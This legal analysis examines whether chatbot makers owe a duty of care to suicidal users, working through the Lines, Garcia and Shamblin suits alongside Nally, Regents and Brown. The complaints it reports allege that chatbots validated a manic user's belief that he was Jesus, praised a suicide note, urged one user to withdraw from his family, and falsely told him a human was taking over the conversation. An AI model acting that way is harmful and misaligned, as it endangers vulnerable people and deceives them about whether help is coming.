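According to Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), Lines learned in 2024 that he had bipolar disorder and told ChatGPT about the diagnosis and his medication. In March 2025, during a manic episode, he came to believe that he was Jesus Christ. He alleges that GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, treated this as a possible divine calling, assured him that he was not delusional, spoke to him as God and endorsed his decision to end his life. He survived a suicide attempt that month and spent almost two weeks in the hospital.

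The complaint alleges that OpenAI gave Lines an inferior and dangerous product because of his disability. It says the chatbot's flattery, humanlike manner and memory of past conversations were especially risky for users with bipolar disorder, and that OpenAI offered it to them without "modification, accommodation, or warning." This reasoning is close to that in *Abrahart*, where a standard feature of the service did particular harm to someone the institution should have planned for.

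Yet none of the seven counts listed at the head of the complaint is a disability claim. They cover product defects, failure to warn, negligence, breach of medical licensing rules, unfair competition and negligent undertaking. Lines wants damages and an order requiring reasonable safeguards. In the passage on disability, Lines says that California law makes "businesses of all kinds" consider disabled people, but names no statute. The wording resembles the state's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which guarantees full and equal services in business establishments of every kind. On that theory, a chatbot is covered simply because a business offers it to the public. The unfair competition count would be the natural place to use the Act, because it can rest on breaches of other laws.

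Coverage is probably easier to establish than intent. The Unruh Act generally requires intentional discrimination unless the business has also violated the federal Americans with Disabilities Act. In *Martinez v. Cot'n Wash* (2022), a blind man could not use a retailer's website with his screen-reading software. A California appellate court held that the federal act does not reach a business that exists only online, and that knowing about a discriminatory effect without fixing it does not prove intent. OpenAI could argue the same about a chatbot it offered to everyone on identical terms. Lines alleges that the company deliberately put growth ahead of users it knew were at risk, but a judge might see that as evidence of negligence rather than discrimination.

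OpenAI could also argue that disability law is about access, and that Lines, if anything, had too much of it. A possible reply is that in *Abrahart* an English court awarded damages for psychiatric injury that a badly designed service had caused, though under a statute that expressly requires adjustments. Linden noted that British service providers have an anticipatory duty much like a university's, so this reply would be easier to make in Britain, if a court accepted that a chatbot is a service.

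An adjustment that restricted the chatbot for anyone who disclosed a bipolar diagnosis would treat disabled users worse, much like a college that sends suicidal students home. Questions about scripture would not reliably identify who needs the adjustment either, because most people who ask them are not manic. A change for all users avoids both problems. For example, after OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's handling of distress, Lines asked it in October 2025 to let him speak with God, and it replied that it could not "role-play or impersonate a divine being."

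The complaint also uses OpenAI's figures to argue that the company could have planned for such users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The complaint puts that at about 800,000 people, but 0.07 percent of the 800 million weekly users it cites is 560,000. Even 560,000 is far more people than a university would need to see before expecting some students to panic at an oral exam. But OpenAI made the estimate seven months after Lines's attempt, so he would still have to show what the company knew in March.

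## Nally and Regents: California's rules on counsellors and colleges

Most of the lawsuits over the deaths of ChatGPT users are in California's courts. In February 2026 the Superior Court in San Francisco coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December 1 Judge Ethan Schulman was handling 33 suits, as The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported, though not all of them concern a death.

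OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If Schulman agrees, the families' product liability claims will probably fail, and the families will have to rely much more on negligence, which requires proving a duty of care. Schulman may find *Nguyen* persuasive, but he has to follow the California Supreme Court. That court has never ruled on a chatbot, but it has ruled on pastors who counseled a suicidal man, on a university whose student attacked a classmate, and on how judges should decide whether anyone has a duty to protect.

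### The pastors and Kenneth Nally

Kenneth Nally began attending Grace Community Church, the largest Protestant church in Los Angeles County, in 1974, while a student at UCLA. The church had more than 10,000 members and about 30 pastoral counselors, who did not charge and relied mainly on scripture and prayer.

By early 1979 Nally was 24 and deeply depressed after a breakup. He told one of the pastors, Rich Thomson, that he had considered suicide as a student, and Thomson thought there was a "vague possibility" that he would do so again. On March 11 Nally attempted suicide. Two other pastors, MacArthur and Rea, visited him in the hospital, and he told each of them separately that he was sorry he had survived. Neither pastor told anyone, because they assumed that the hospital staff knew about his state of mind.

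A hospital psychiatrist recommended that Nally enter a psychiatric hospital. Nally and his father were reluctant, and Nally went to stay with MacArthur instead. MacArthur encouraged him to keep his appointments with the psychiatrist and sent him to a doctor who was also a church deacon. The deacon also recommended a psychiatric hospital, but Nally refused. That evening the psychiatrist offered to arrange an involuntary commitment, but Nally's parents declined.

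Eleven days before he died, Nally asked Thomson whether Christians who die by suicide are still saved. Thomson replied that "a person who is once saved is always saved," but added that it would be wrong to think in such terms. He arranged a physical examination for Nally but did not refer him to a psychiatrist. Some days later Nally mentioned that he might see a psychologist, and Thomson recommended one. Nally saw that psychologist and then visited a clinic. He died on April 1.

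His parents sued the church and four pastors for "clergyman malpractice," negligence and outrageous conduct. They alleged, among other things, that the pastors had discouraged him from getting psychiatric care. After hearing the parents' evidence, the trial judge ruled that it was too weak for a jury and ended the case. The Court of Appeal disagreed and held that counselors who are not therapists, religious or secular, must refer a suicidal person to professionals who can prevent the suicide.

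The California Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). All seven justices agreed that the parents should lose, but they split five to two over whether the pastors had owed Nally any duty.

### Why the majority refused a duty to refer

Chief Justice Lucas first considered whether the pastors had a special relationship with Nally. California's high court had imposed a duty to prevent suicide in two cases from the 1960s, and in both the patient died in a psychiatric ward whose staff knew of the danger. The pastors had neither custody of Nally nor control over his surroundings. Nor would knowing of the danger have been enough. Lucas wrote that "mere foreseeability of the harm or knowledge of the danger" does not create a special relationship. Dyer made the same objection to *Schieszler* and *Shin* twenty years later.

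Lucas then considered a list of policy factors that California judges still use. The list comes from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), a suit by a guest who had cut his hand on a broken faucet in his host's apartment.

| *Rowland* factor, in plain words | What the *Nally* majority made of it |
|---|---|
| Could the defendant foresee the harm? | Perhaps, but that is not enough for a duty |
| Is it certain that the plaintiff was hurt? | No discussion, since Nally had died |
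| How closely is the defendant's conduct connected to the injury? | "Tenuous at best," because five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined him after his attempt |
| How blameworthy was the defendant? | Liability would place blame unreasonably |
| Would a duty prevent future harm? | It might deter people in need from seeking help |
| How heavy is the burden, and what would happen to the community? | A duty might stifle free and religious counseling |
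| Can defendants get insurance, at what cost, and how many have it? | Churches could buy it, but too few suits existed to show its value |

Lucas feared that people might keep quiet if they thought that confiding in a pastor could get them committed to a psychiatric ward against their will. He also doubted that a referral would achieve much, since a psychiatrist may decline to take the patient. The legislature had exempted clergy from the licensing rules for counselors and shielded volunteers who give first aid, which suggested that it wanted to encourage private help.

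Justice Kaufman, joined by Justice Broussard, thought the pastors had owed Nally a "minimal duty" to recognize the limits of their competence and advise him to see a professional. Because they had done so more than once, Kaufman agreed that the parents should lose. He accused the majority of confusing duty with causation, much as Sugarman later accused the same court of confusing duty with breach in the Target case.

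Kaufman's duty avoids most of the problems that worried Lucas. Advising someone to see a doctor does not expose that person to commitment and takes no clinical skill. The Court of Appeal had asked for much more, at one point requiring counselors to make sure the person was under professional care. The majority rejected that broad duty without explaining why the narrower one would be harmful.

The two opinions also describe the church differently. Lucas quoted MacArthur's testimony that the church had no professional or clinical counseling ministry. Kaufman pointed out that about half the people the church counseled came from outside the congregation, and that Thomson had written a training guide listing suicide, deep depression and schizophrenia among the problems a pastor could handle. The difference matters because the majority left open, in a footnote, the liability of counselors "who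 hold themselves out as professionals," which Kaufman thought the pastors had done.

### What California asks of therapists

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and he later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows that a patient is likely to injure an identifiable person must use reasonable care to protect that person, which may mean warning them or telling the police. Most states now have some version of this duty, according to VOX-Pol's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*

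The parents in *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978) tried to extend *Tarasoff* to suicide. Their daughter had died while seeing a psychiatrist as an outpatient, and they argued that he should have warned them. The Court of Appeal refused. *Tarasoff* had allowed therapists to break a confidence to avert danger to others, and the judges thought that requiring disclosure when patients endangered only themselves could inhibit treatment.

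A psychiatrist still has to treat a suicidal patient competently. The *Bellah* judges said that the parents' allegations would have supported an ordinary malpractice claim if the parents had sued within the one-year limit. In *Nally*, Lucas stressed that this part of the opinion did not decide the case, and that psychiatrists do not have to guarantee a patient's safety.

California law requires therapists to do more for a stranger whom a patient threatens than for the family of a patient who threatens suicide. Requiring a chatbot provider to call a suicidal user's parents would demand more of the company than *Bellah* required of a psychiatrist. Massachusetts requires a university to notify a student's emergency contact in some cases, but a university is not the student's therapist.

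### The stabbing in the UCLA laboratory

After enrolling at UCLA, Damon Thompson began having auditory hallucinations and came to believe that other students were criticizing him. Administrators learned of his delusions and tried to get him treatment. During a chemistry lab, he stabbed a classmate, Katherine Rosen. She survived and sued the university and several employees for failing to protect her.

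A divided Court of Appeal found no duty. The California Supreme Court reversed in *The Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018), two months before the Massachusetts justices decided *Nguyen*. The California court identified features that established special relationships share. One party depends on the other for protection, and the other has more control over the means of providing it. The relationship has boundaries, so the duty covers a limited community, not the whole public. The relationship often benefits the party that owes the duty, as a shop benefits from its customers.

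Colleges have all of these features. Rosen could not choose who worked near her in the lab or find out what the administration knew about Thompson, while the university could watch him, discipline him or keep him out. Enrollment defines the community, and students pay to belong to it.

The justices limited the duty to foreseeable violence in the classroom or during "curricular activities," because a college has real control there. The duty would not cover a fight at an off-campus party. In 1986 a California court had similarly held that schools must protect pupils on the premises during the school day but not after they have gone home.

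*Regents* is stricter than *Nguyen* because a college can breach its duty without actually knowing that a student was dangerous, if it should have realized it. When the case returned to the California Court of Appeal, the court let Rosen's suit continue against all but one defendant (*Regents of the Univ. of Cal. v. Superior Court*, 2018).

The ruling does not address students who endanger only themselves, and Stanford's settlement with Katie Meyer's family did not resolve that question. A court could extend the reasoning in *Regents* to a suicide in a place the college controls, but *Nally* would be an obstacle, and a student in crisis is usually alone in a bedroom rather than in a lab like the one in *Regents*.

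### Brown's two steps

After *Regents*, California's lower courts still disagreed about how the special relationship related to the *Rowland* factors, and some treated the factors as an independent way to establish a duty. The California Supreme Court unanimously resolved the disagreement in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, a suit by athletes whose coach had abused them.

A judge must now first ask whether a special relationship "or some other set of circumstances" creates a duty to protect. If neither does, the plaintiff loses. If one does, the judge uses the *Rowland* factors to decide whether policy reasons justify limiting or rejecting that duty. The factors cannot create a duty when the first step has failed, as the law firm Severson & Werson explains.

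The lower court in *Brown* had used this method to find that USA Taekwondo, the sport's governing body, had a special relationship with the coach but the Olympic Committee did not. The justices approved the method without deciding whether the lower court had applied it correctly, according to Horvitz & Levy, which represented USA Taekwondo.

Under *Brown*, much of *Nally* would now be unnecessary, because Lucas could have stopped once he found no special relationship or other source of a duty. The same rule weakens the best policy argument of families suing chatbot companies, which is that displaying a crisis line number would put almost no burden on the company. Burden is a *Rowland* factor, and under *Brown* a light burden cannot create a duty where there is no special relationship or other source of one.

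The first step applies only to a duty to *protect* someone from a danger the defendant did not create. For people's own conduct, section 1714 of California's Civil Code requires everyone to use reasonable care by default. Plaintiffs suing TikTok and Google cited this rule alongside *Brown* in a filing posted on the legal database Trellis. Where this rule applies, the company has a duty unless it persuades the judge that the *Rowland* factors justify an exception.

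### Nally as a precedent for chatbots

If a user tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot answers kindly but never suggests getting help, the provider would cite *Nally* and have a strong case. MacArthur had no duty to refer Nally even though Nally was living in his house, whereas the provider has never met the user and controls only what appears on the screen.

The family could point out that the *Nally* majority was protecting "voluntary, noncommercial and noncustodial relationships." OpenAI sells subscriptions, and because it is not a church, a court would not have to judge religious teaching. *Regents* does count benefit to the defendant as a feature of special relationships, but the court did not say in either case that taking money is enough to create one.

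They could also argue that the facts were unusual. Half a dozen doctors had seen Nally, and his parents knew he was suicidal and had turned down an involuntary commitment, so one more referral would probably have changed little. A person who has told only a chatbot is in much more danger. This difference helps the family on causation, but Lucas found no special relationship before he considered the doctors.

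The footnote about holding oneself out as a professional may be more useful. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), Zane Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT was in effect practicing psychotherapy without a license. That allegation concerns what the chatbot did, while the footnote depends on how the defendant presented itself. A companion app that advertises an AI therapist would fit the footnote easily. A general-purpose assistant whose maker tells users not to treat it as a professional would fit much less well, unless the chatbot itself claimed such skills in conversation. The *Nally* majority gave little weight to Thomson's training guide, so a family would want plainer evidence than that.

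*Nally* is a much weaker precedent when the family alleges that the chatbot's words made the crisis worse. The parents in *Nally* also made this kind of claim. In an earlier round of the case, according to the opinion on FindLaw, a psychiatrist stated that the pastors had increased Nally's despair and so caused his suicide. By the time the case reached the California Supreme Court, the claim rested largely on a tape of Thomson telling a class that believers who die by suicide still go to heaven.

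The court left open the possibility that a counselor could be liable for words. It repeated the rule from *Tate v. Canonica*, under which outrageous conduct can support a claim if it was a substantial factor in the suicide. The parents lost because they could not prove what Thomson had said to their son. The trial judge had reasonably excluded a tape of a class Thomson taught 18 months after Nally's death.

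Chatbot conversations leave a transcript. If the family can recover it, a jury can read every reply in order, with the times, instead of guessing what was said from a later lecture. The parties will argue about what the words mean and whether they mattered, but a family is unlikely to lose for lack of evidence of the conversations, as the Nallys did.

*Tate* concerned intentional wrongs, and "outrageous" is a hard standard to meet. A family suing for negligence would instead rely on section 1714 and argue that the replies were the company's own conduct. McGuireWoods reports that Shamblin's parents accuse OpenAI of offering "validation and guidance that increased risk" while it collected data about their son's suicidal thoughts. OpenAI could respond that its software merely failed to help, which would bring the case back under *Nally*.

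Many real conversations will fall between these descriptions. Thomson's answer to Nally about salvation was sincere and included a warning, but a man looking for permission might have heard only the reassurance. It would be harsh to call that one answer risk creation. A chatbot that gave the same reassurance every night for a month, without the warning, would be much harder to defend.

### Applying the cases to AI companies

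No court appears to have applied *Nally*, *Regents* or *Brown* to an AI company. OpenAI is fighting a suit in a Florida federal court over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. A ruling in that case would concern danger to others and apply another state's law.

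Scholars have been more interested in *Tarasoff*. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, a Lawfare article, Drexel University law professor Lior (2026) asks whether AI companies should have a similar duty when they determine that a user is a serious danger to themselves or others. Lior thinks the duty could extend to AI companies' relationships with their users, but that courts should limit it according to the nature of the relationship and the reliability of the company's information.

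Applying the duty to users who endanger themselves would go beyond *Tarasoff* as interpreted in *Bellah*. A company would also find it harder than a therapist, who knows the patient, to judge reliably whether someone is in danger. A message about ending one's life may come from a novelist, a worried friend or someone testing the software. The chatbot could often find out by asking, though *Nally* does not require it to.

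## Garcia v. Character Technologies: a duty found at the pleading stage

The first major ruling on a chatbot company's duty to a user who died by suicide was *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that the user's mother had alleged enough to establish a duty of care. Conway relied on risk creation, the rule for defendants whose own conduct causes a danger, and did not find a special relationship.

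Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app offers companion chatbots that imitate fictional people, celebrities and professionals, and at the time it was rated for ages 12 and up. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted to it within a couple of months, withdrew to his bedroom and came to feel he was in love with a character from *Game of Thrones*. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. Sewell exchanged messages with the character moments before he died in February 2024.

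Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google, where both men had worked. The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the suit at the pleading stage.

### How the judge found a duty

Character Technologies argued that it had no special relationship with Sewell. Under Florida law, a defendant who otherwise has no duty to prevent a suicide can acquire one by taking custody and control of the person. Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody or control of her son. Her lawyers argued that the company's control over the app, which they said it aimed at minors, was enough.

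Conway rejected that argument because they cited no authority for it. She pointed to a Florida ruling that a hospital's duty to a patient in its custody rests solely on the confinement and the hospital's ability to supervise, monitor and restrain the patient. A chatbot company can monitor a conversation but cannot confine the user.

Garcia's other argument succeeded. It came from *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), a case about a man whose trenching machine struck a buried power cable. The Florida Supreme Court held that anyone whose activity "creates a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" has a legal duty to them. Florida judges call the area of danger a "zone of risk." Conway applied the rule in four steps:

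1. The defendants released Character.AI to the public.
2. The release created a foreseeable risk. Garcia alleged that the defendants knew of the danger. For example, Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's words, and Google had refused to release a chatbot that the founders developed there, citing its safety and fairness policies.
3. The defendants were in a position to control the risk, which a later Florida appellate decision requires.
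4. They therefore had a duty "either to lessen the risk or see that sufficient precautions are taken."

None of these steps requires a special relationship or requires the company to have known anything about Sewell. Under *Nguyen*, a university has a duty to get help for a particular student once its staff learn of that student's attempt or stated plan. Under Conway's reasoning, Character Technologies had a duty to take reasonable care to make its app safe for the people who might use it, and that duty began when the company released the app, before Sewell used it. Conway did not decide what precautions the duty would have required.

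In about two pages on duty, Conway cited Florida decisions in which a defendant without a duty was not liable for a suicide, then turned to *McCain* without explaining how the two lines of cases fit together. The custody rule may cover defendants who fail to stop a suicide, while *McCain* covers those who help bring one about, which would match the two exceptions in *McLaughlin v. Sullivan*. But an appeals court might object that almost any popular product poses a foreseeable risk to somebody, and require more than that in a suicide case. Conway also did not discuss whether the suicide was a superseding cause, the argument that used to defeat most of these claims.

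### Design, words and the meaning of "product"

Garcia also sued under strict product liability, which does not require proof of negligence. The defendants replied that Character.AI is a service, not a product. Florida follows a section of the Restatement (Second) that lists a car, a water heater and a chair as products but never defines "product."

Courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products. A federal court in Connecticut, for instance, rejected a mother's product liability claim over a video game that she said had inspired a player to stab her son. But a Florida trial court ruled in 2022 that Lyft's app was a product. The plaintiff, who had been hit by a Lyft driver, blamed the app's design for distracting the driver.

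Conway adopted the same distinction between content and design. Some of Garcia's complaints were about content, such as sexual conversations and characters' remarks about suicide. Others were about design: the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway held that the app is a product to the extent that a claim arises from defects in its design, but not where the claim arises from "ideas or expressions within the app." She added that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects," which lets a family present the conversations as the result of a defective design.

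The line between a chatbot's design and what it says is hard to draw. The three dots that make a character seem to be typing are clearly design. But Garcia's list of human mannerisms also included stuttering and "Uhm," which are part of the text. A tendency to agree with whatever the user believes could be treated as a design choice the company made in training or as something the chatbot said in a particular conversation. Families of adult users will want to call it a design choice.

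Law professor Bambauer criticizes much of the order in the commentary *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* but thinks the product ruling is correct. Others object to strict liability itself. John McGinnis of Northwestern University, quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), argues that it could discourage companies from releasing AI systems that do more good than harm. That objection is much weaker against the negligence claim, which a company can defeat by showing that it took reasonable care.

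The order also affects developers that do not run the chatbot themselves. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI was first built at Google and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing services. Conway let her pursue Google as the maker of a component part, but noted that using technology similar to what Google had made public would not have been enough. Conway also let her pursue Google for aiding and abetting. That claim requires actual knowledge, but here the knowledge concerned a defective product rather than a user in danger.

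Judge Conway's ruling does not bind other judges. OpenAI is also arguing in three suits over the Florida State University shooting that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims because users have a right to receive the chatbot's output. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, explains that if the Constitution protects this output, most tort claims, including negligence, would probably fail unless the plaintiff could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence.

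Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. In 1976 the Supreme Court had let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men whom the law barred from buying beer. But the defendants also had to show that the output was speech, and Conway thought they had not. They compared the characters to those in video games and to people on social media, without explaining how they were alike. The Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music.

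She also drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI tool decide which posts to remove. Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She left the question open, so the defendants could have raised it again later.

The ruling drew strong criticism. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a free-speech group, calls the analysis "cursory." Bambauer argues that a superhero film is speech even if the studio chose every line to please paying customers, and that words written to answer a person's questions are about as expressive as a product can be. Conway herself had called the output "expressions" in her product ruling. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that courts should not abandon free-speech principles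 because of tragic cases.

The critics have the stronger general argument. It would be strange if a state could forbid chatbots to criticize its governor, to use Bambauer's example. But protecting the output from censorship would not necessarily protect a company from liability for failing to include a reporting tool. If a higher court held that chatbot output is speech, Garcia's claims about design would be much stronger than her claims about what the characters said.

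### What the judge dismissed, and how the case ended

Conway dismissed only one claim on its merits, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for such a claim, and Sewell's interactions all took place through a screen. The conduct was also not directed at Garcia, who was not present for it. California law may be less strict about contact under *Tate v. Canonica*. Garcia had already agreed to drop Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the founders could still argue later that a Florida court lacked personal jurisdiction over them.

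In July 2025 Conway refused to let the companies appeal immediately, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning (MLex, *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case*, 2025). The parties then settled. The settlement filing of January 7, 2026 covered Character.AI, its founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The companies did not disclose the terms, and the filings contained no admission of liability (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026).

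No jury therefore decided whether the app caused Sewell's decline, or whether a reasonable company would have acted differently. Conway's statement that the defendants created a foreseeable risk rests on allegations she had to accept as true at the pleading stage, so it is not a finding of fact. Soon after the order, law professor Goldman warned in a post, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope" about how such lawsuits will end. Even a plaintiff who wins may not collect much from a small provider. Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026).

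### What carries over to adults

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats, which leaves adults as the intended users of that feature. Sewell's age mattered to only some parts of Conway's order.

| Step in the order | Did it depend on age? | For an adult user |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control, so they owed a duty | No | The same argument is available |
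| The app is a product where the claim concerns its design | No, though one alleged defect was the lack of age checks | Complaints about human mannerisms or missing reporting tools remain |
| The output is not yet protected speech | No | The same |
| Google may be liable as the maker of a component | No | The same |
| Breaking a safety statute counts as negligence | Yes, because the statute concerns sexual conduct shown online to children under 16 | Unavailable under that statute |
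| The company failed to warn | Largely, because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app | The adult would have had to act on the warning |
| The company deceived users | Partly, because Garcia said that Sewell, like many children his age, could not understand that the character was not real | The adult must have been misled |
| The company unjustly kept the user's money and data | Partly, because Garcia rejected any contract her son had made as a minor | The terms of service will usually bind the adult |

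Age came up in the duty analysis only in the argument that Conway rejected, about the company's control over an app aimed at minors. The *McCain* rule protects "others," with no age limit. Google employees' warning also concerned users in general. An adult in a manic or psychotic episode may be no better able than a 14-year-old to remember that a character is not real.

The later stages would be harder for an adult's family. Garcia could describe a boy whose troubles grew after he downloaded the app. If a user had been depressed for years, as Han Nguyen had, the company would argue that the illness caused the death. Jurors may also assign more of the blame to an adult, as the jury did in the Allegheny College case. Some of the simplest precautions for a child, such as checking ages or involving a parent, would not protect an adult.

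The duty Conway found also covers only the risk the app creates. It would not help the family of an adult who was already suicidal and received a polite but unhelpful reply, unless the reply or the app's design made things worse.

A California judge could find a similar duty under section 1714, and *Brown* would not prevent that. But the company could then ask for an exception under the *Rowland* factors, and Conway did not weigh the burden on the company or the effect on other users.

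## Shamblin v. OpenAI and Gavalas v. Google: adult deaths before the courts

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a chatbot company owes a duty of care to an adult user. Judge Conway's order in *Garcia* concerned a 14-year-old boy. Suits that could settle the question include those over the deaths of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old ChatGPT user, and Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old user of Google's Gemini. Most of the public information about both men comes from their families' complaints, and no jury has tested it.

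### Zane Shamblin and ChatGPT

Shamblin began using ChatGPT in October 2023 for computer science coursework at Texas A&M University. According to The Lanier Law Firm's *Amended Complaint* (2026), which updates the suit his parents filed in November 2025, ChatGPT behaved at first like a study tool. When he mentioned in January 2024 that he was putting off finding a therapist, it encouraged him to look for one. By late 2024, his parents allege, OpenAI had changed ChatGPT so that it used slang, remembered personal details between conversations and presented itself as a friend. He became anxious and depressed at about the same time, and in December a doctor prescribed antidepressants.

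On June 2, 2025, he told ChatGPT that he had been thinking about suicide every day for about two months. The conversation lasted almost four hours. ChatGPT mentioned a crisis line twice and told him that it would always be there.

Two days later he stopped answering his parents' calls. They allege that ChatGPT then encouraged him to stay away from them. When he felt guilty about ignoring his mother's birthday, it replied that "you don't owe anyone your presence." In mid-June his parents saw that his phone had not moved for days and asked the police to check on him. ChatGPT described the visit as "violating." When he didn't answer a call from his father, ChatGPT described this as a "power move." His parents say that nothing he had told ChatGPT suggested a problem between them.

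On July 4 he wrote that he was ignoring his siblings and his grandmother. ChatGPT sent a message that a human trained to support him was taking over the conversation. When he asked whether it could really do that, it replied that it could not and that the message appeared automatically.

On the night of July 24, Shamblin told ChatGPT that he had written a note and planned to end his life. They exchanged messages for more than four hours. His parents allege that ChatGPT praised the note and called him strong for keeping to his plan. They say that when he mentioned he would miss his younger brother's graduation, it did not treat that as a reason to stay alive. It mentioned the crisis line once. In the last 17 minutes he said goodbye repeatedly, and the message promising a human appeared five times. No human joined the conversation, and he died early on July 25.

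CNN reviewed nearly 70 pages of messages from Shamblin's last hours and excerpts from thousands of earlier pages. It found that ChatGPT had repeatedly encouraged him as he discussed ending his life, according to a report carried by KTVZ. That supports his parents' account of the final night. Their account of the earlier months is easier to dispute, because a complaint quotes the worst replies. OpenAI could point to the advice about a therapist, or to ChatGPT's offer on July 4 to help him write a short message to his siblings.

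His parents nearly missed this evidence. His roommate suggested looking at the chat history, and his mother got into the account by resetting the password through his college email.

### The duties his parents plead

In the broadest allegation about knowledge, Shamblin's parents say that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, knew that an addictive and flattering chatbot would lead some users to depression, psychosis or suicide. They also allege that the company cut short its safety testing to release GPT-4o in 2024 and did not warn users. These allegations fit the reasoning in *Garcia*, where the duty began when the developer released its app.

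His parents also say that ChatGPT immediately recognized his reference to suicide on June 2, and that nobody told his family. That argument is closer to *Nguyen*, if what software detects can count as a company's knowledge.

Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a summary by one of the groups representing the parents, lists claims including defective design and failure to warn, each pleaded as both strict product liability and negligence, along with wrongful death and unfair competition. All concern the company's own conduct, so the parents can argue that it created the risk and may not need to show a special relationship. Unlike Michael Lines, they do not plead negligent undertaking, judging by the list.

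They add two claims based on criminal law, one for aiding and encouraging suicide and one for manslaughter, which no earlier plaintiff had accused OpenAI of. Both support a theory of negligence per se, under which breaking a safety law counts as carelessness. In California this helps to prove breach, but the plaintiff must still show that the defendant owed a duty.

The claim about encouraging suicide is hard to prove because the statute punishes only deliberate conduct. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old who died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records tried to use the same law. A California appeals court held that the law requires active and intentional participation in the events leading to the death. Software has no intentions in the legal sense, so a family would have to prove that the people who ran the company had the required intent. Involuntary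 manslaughter requires only a grave lack of care, which may be why the lawyers added it.

### The safer designs they say were feasible

In California, if a family shows that a product's design caused the harm, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks, and the jury may consider whether a safer design was practical. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) lists escalating crises and ending conversations about self-harm among the alternative designs in the complaint by Shamblin's parents. The Express Tribune reports that the parents also want the court to order such changes.

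| Change the parents want | What it might have done for Shamblin | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| End conversations about self-harm automatically | Stopped the replies that praised his plan | It would have left him alone, with nobody else aware |
| Alert an emergency contact | Reached parents who had sent the police to his door in June | An adult may not have named a contact or may refuse consent |
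| Warn users clearly about risks to mental health | Made him more wary when the chatbot's manner changed | He had used it safely for a year and might have ignored the warning |

The alert looks like the most useful of these. In most of the college cases, families struggled to prove that a phone call would have changed anything. Shamblin's parents can point to June 17, when they acted on much less than a stated plan. OpenAI could answer that the police visit did not save him. But Shamblin told the officers and his parents that he was fine, and he had told only ChatGPT otherwise.

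The false promise of a human helper resembles an undertaking, because OpenAI's software announced a protective step that nobody took. Reliance would be hard to prove, since Shamblin learned on July 4 that the message was false. The promise is better evidence that the software could recognize an emergency. If OpenAI had built a system to detect such moments, it will struggle to argue that connecting it to a real person was impossible, though it could still argue that doing so for every user would cost too much or produce too many false alarms.

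### One judge for the California suits

Judge Schulman is now handling Shamblin's case in San Francisco as part of Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431. Lawyers for seven families and survivors asked for coordination in November 2025, and OpenAI supported the request. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, opposed it, as did the bank acting as executor for Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on February 3, 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), which covered twelve cases.

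Coordination gives one judge control of evidence-gathering and pretrial arguments but does not require a single trial. In their petition, the lawyers estimated that preparing the first eight cases would require deposing at least 20 OpenAI employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. All eight cases concern GPT-4o and harm that began in or after April 2025. The plaintiffs all blame the chatbot's memory, humanlike manner, flattery and constant availability, and the way it prolonged conversations.

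Murphy's order also paused every case, including challenges to the complaints, until a permanent judge took over. That is the stage at which Conway decided that Garcia had alleged a duty, so the order postponed the same question for OpenAI's users. Schulman's answer could affect all the cases at once, including those of several adults.

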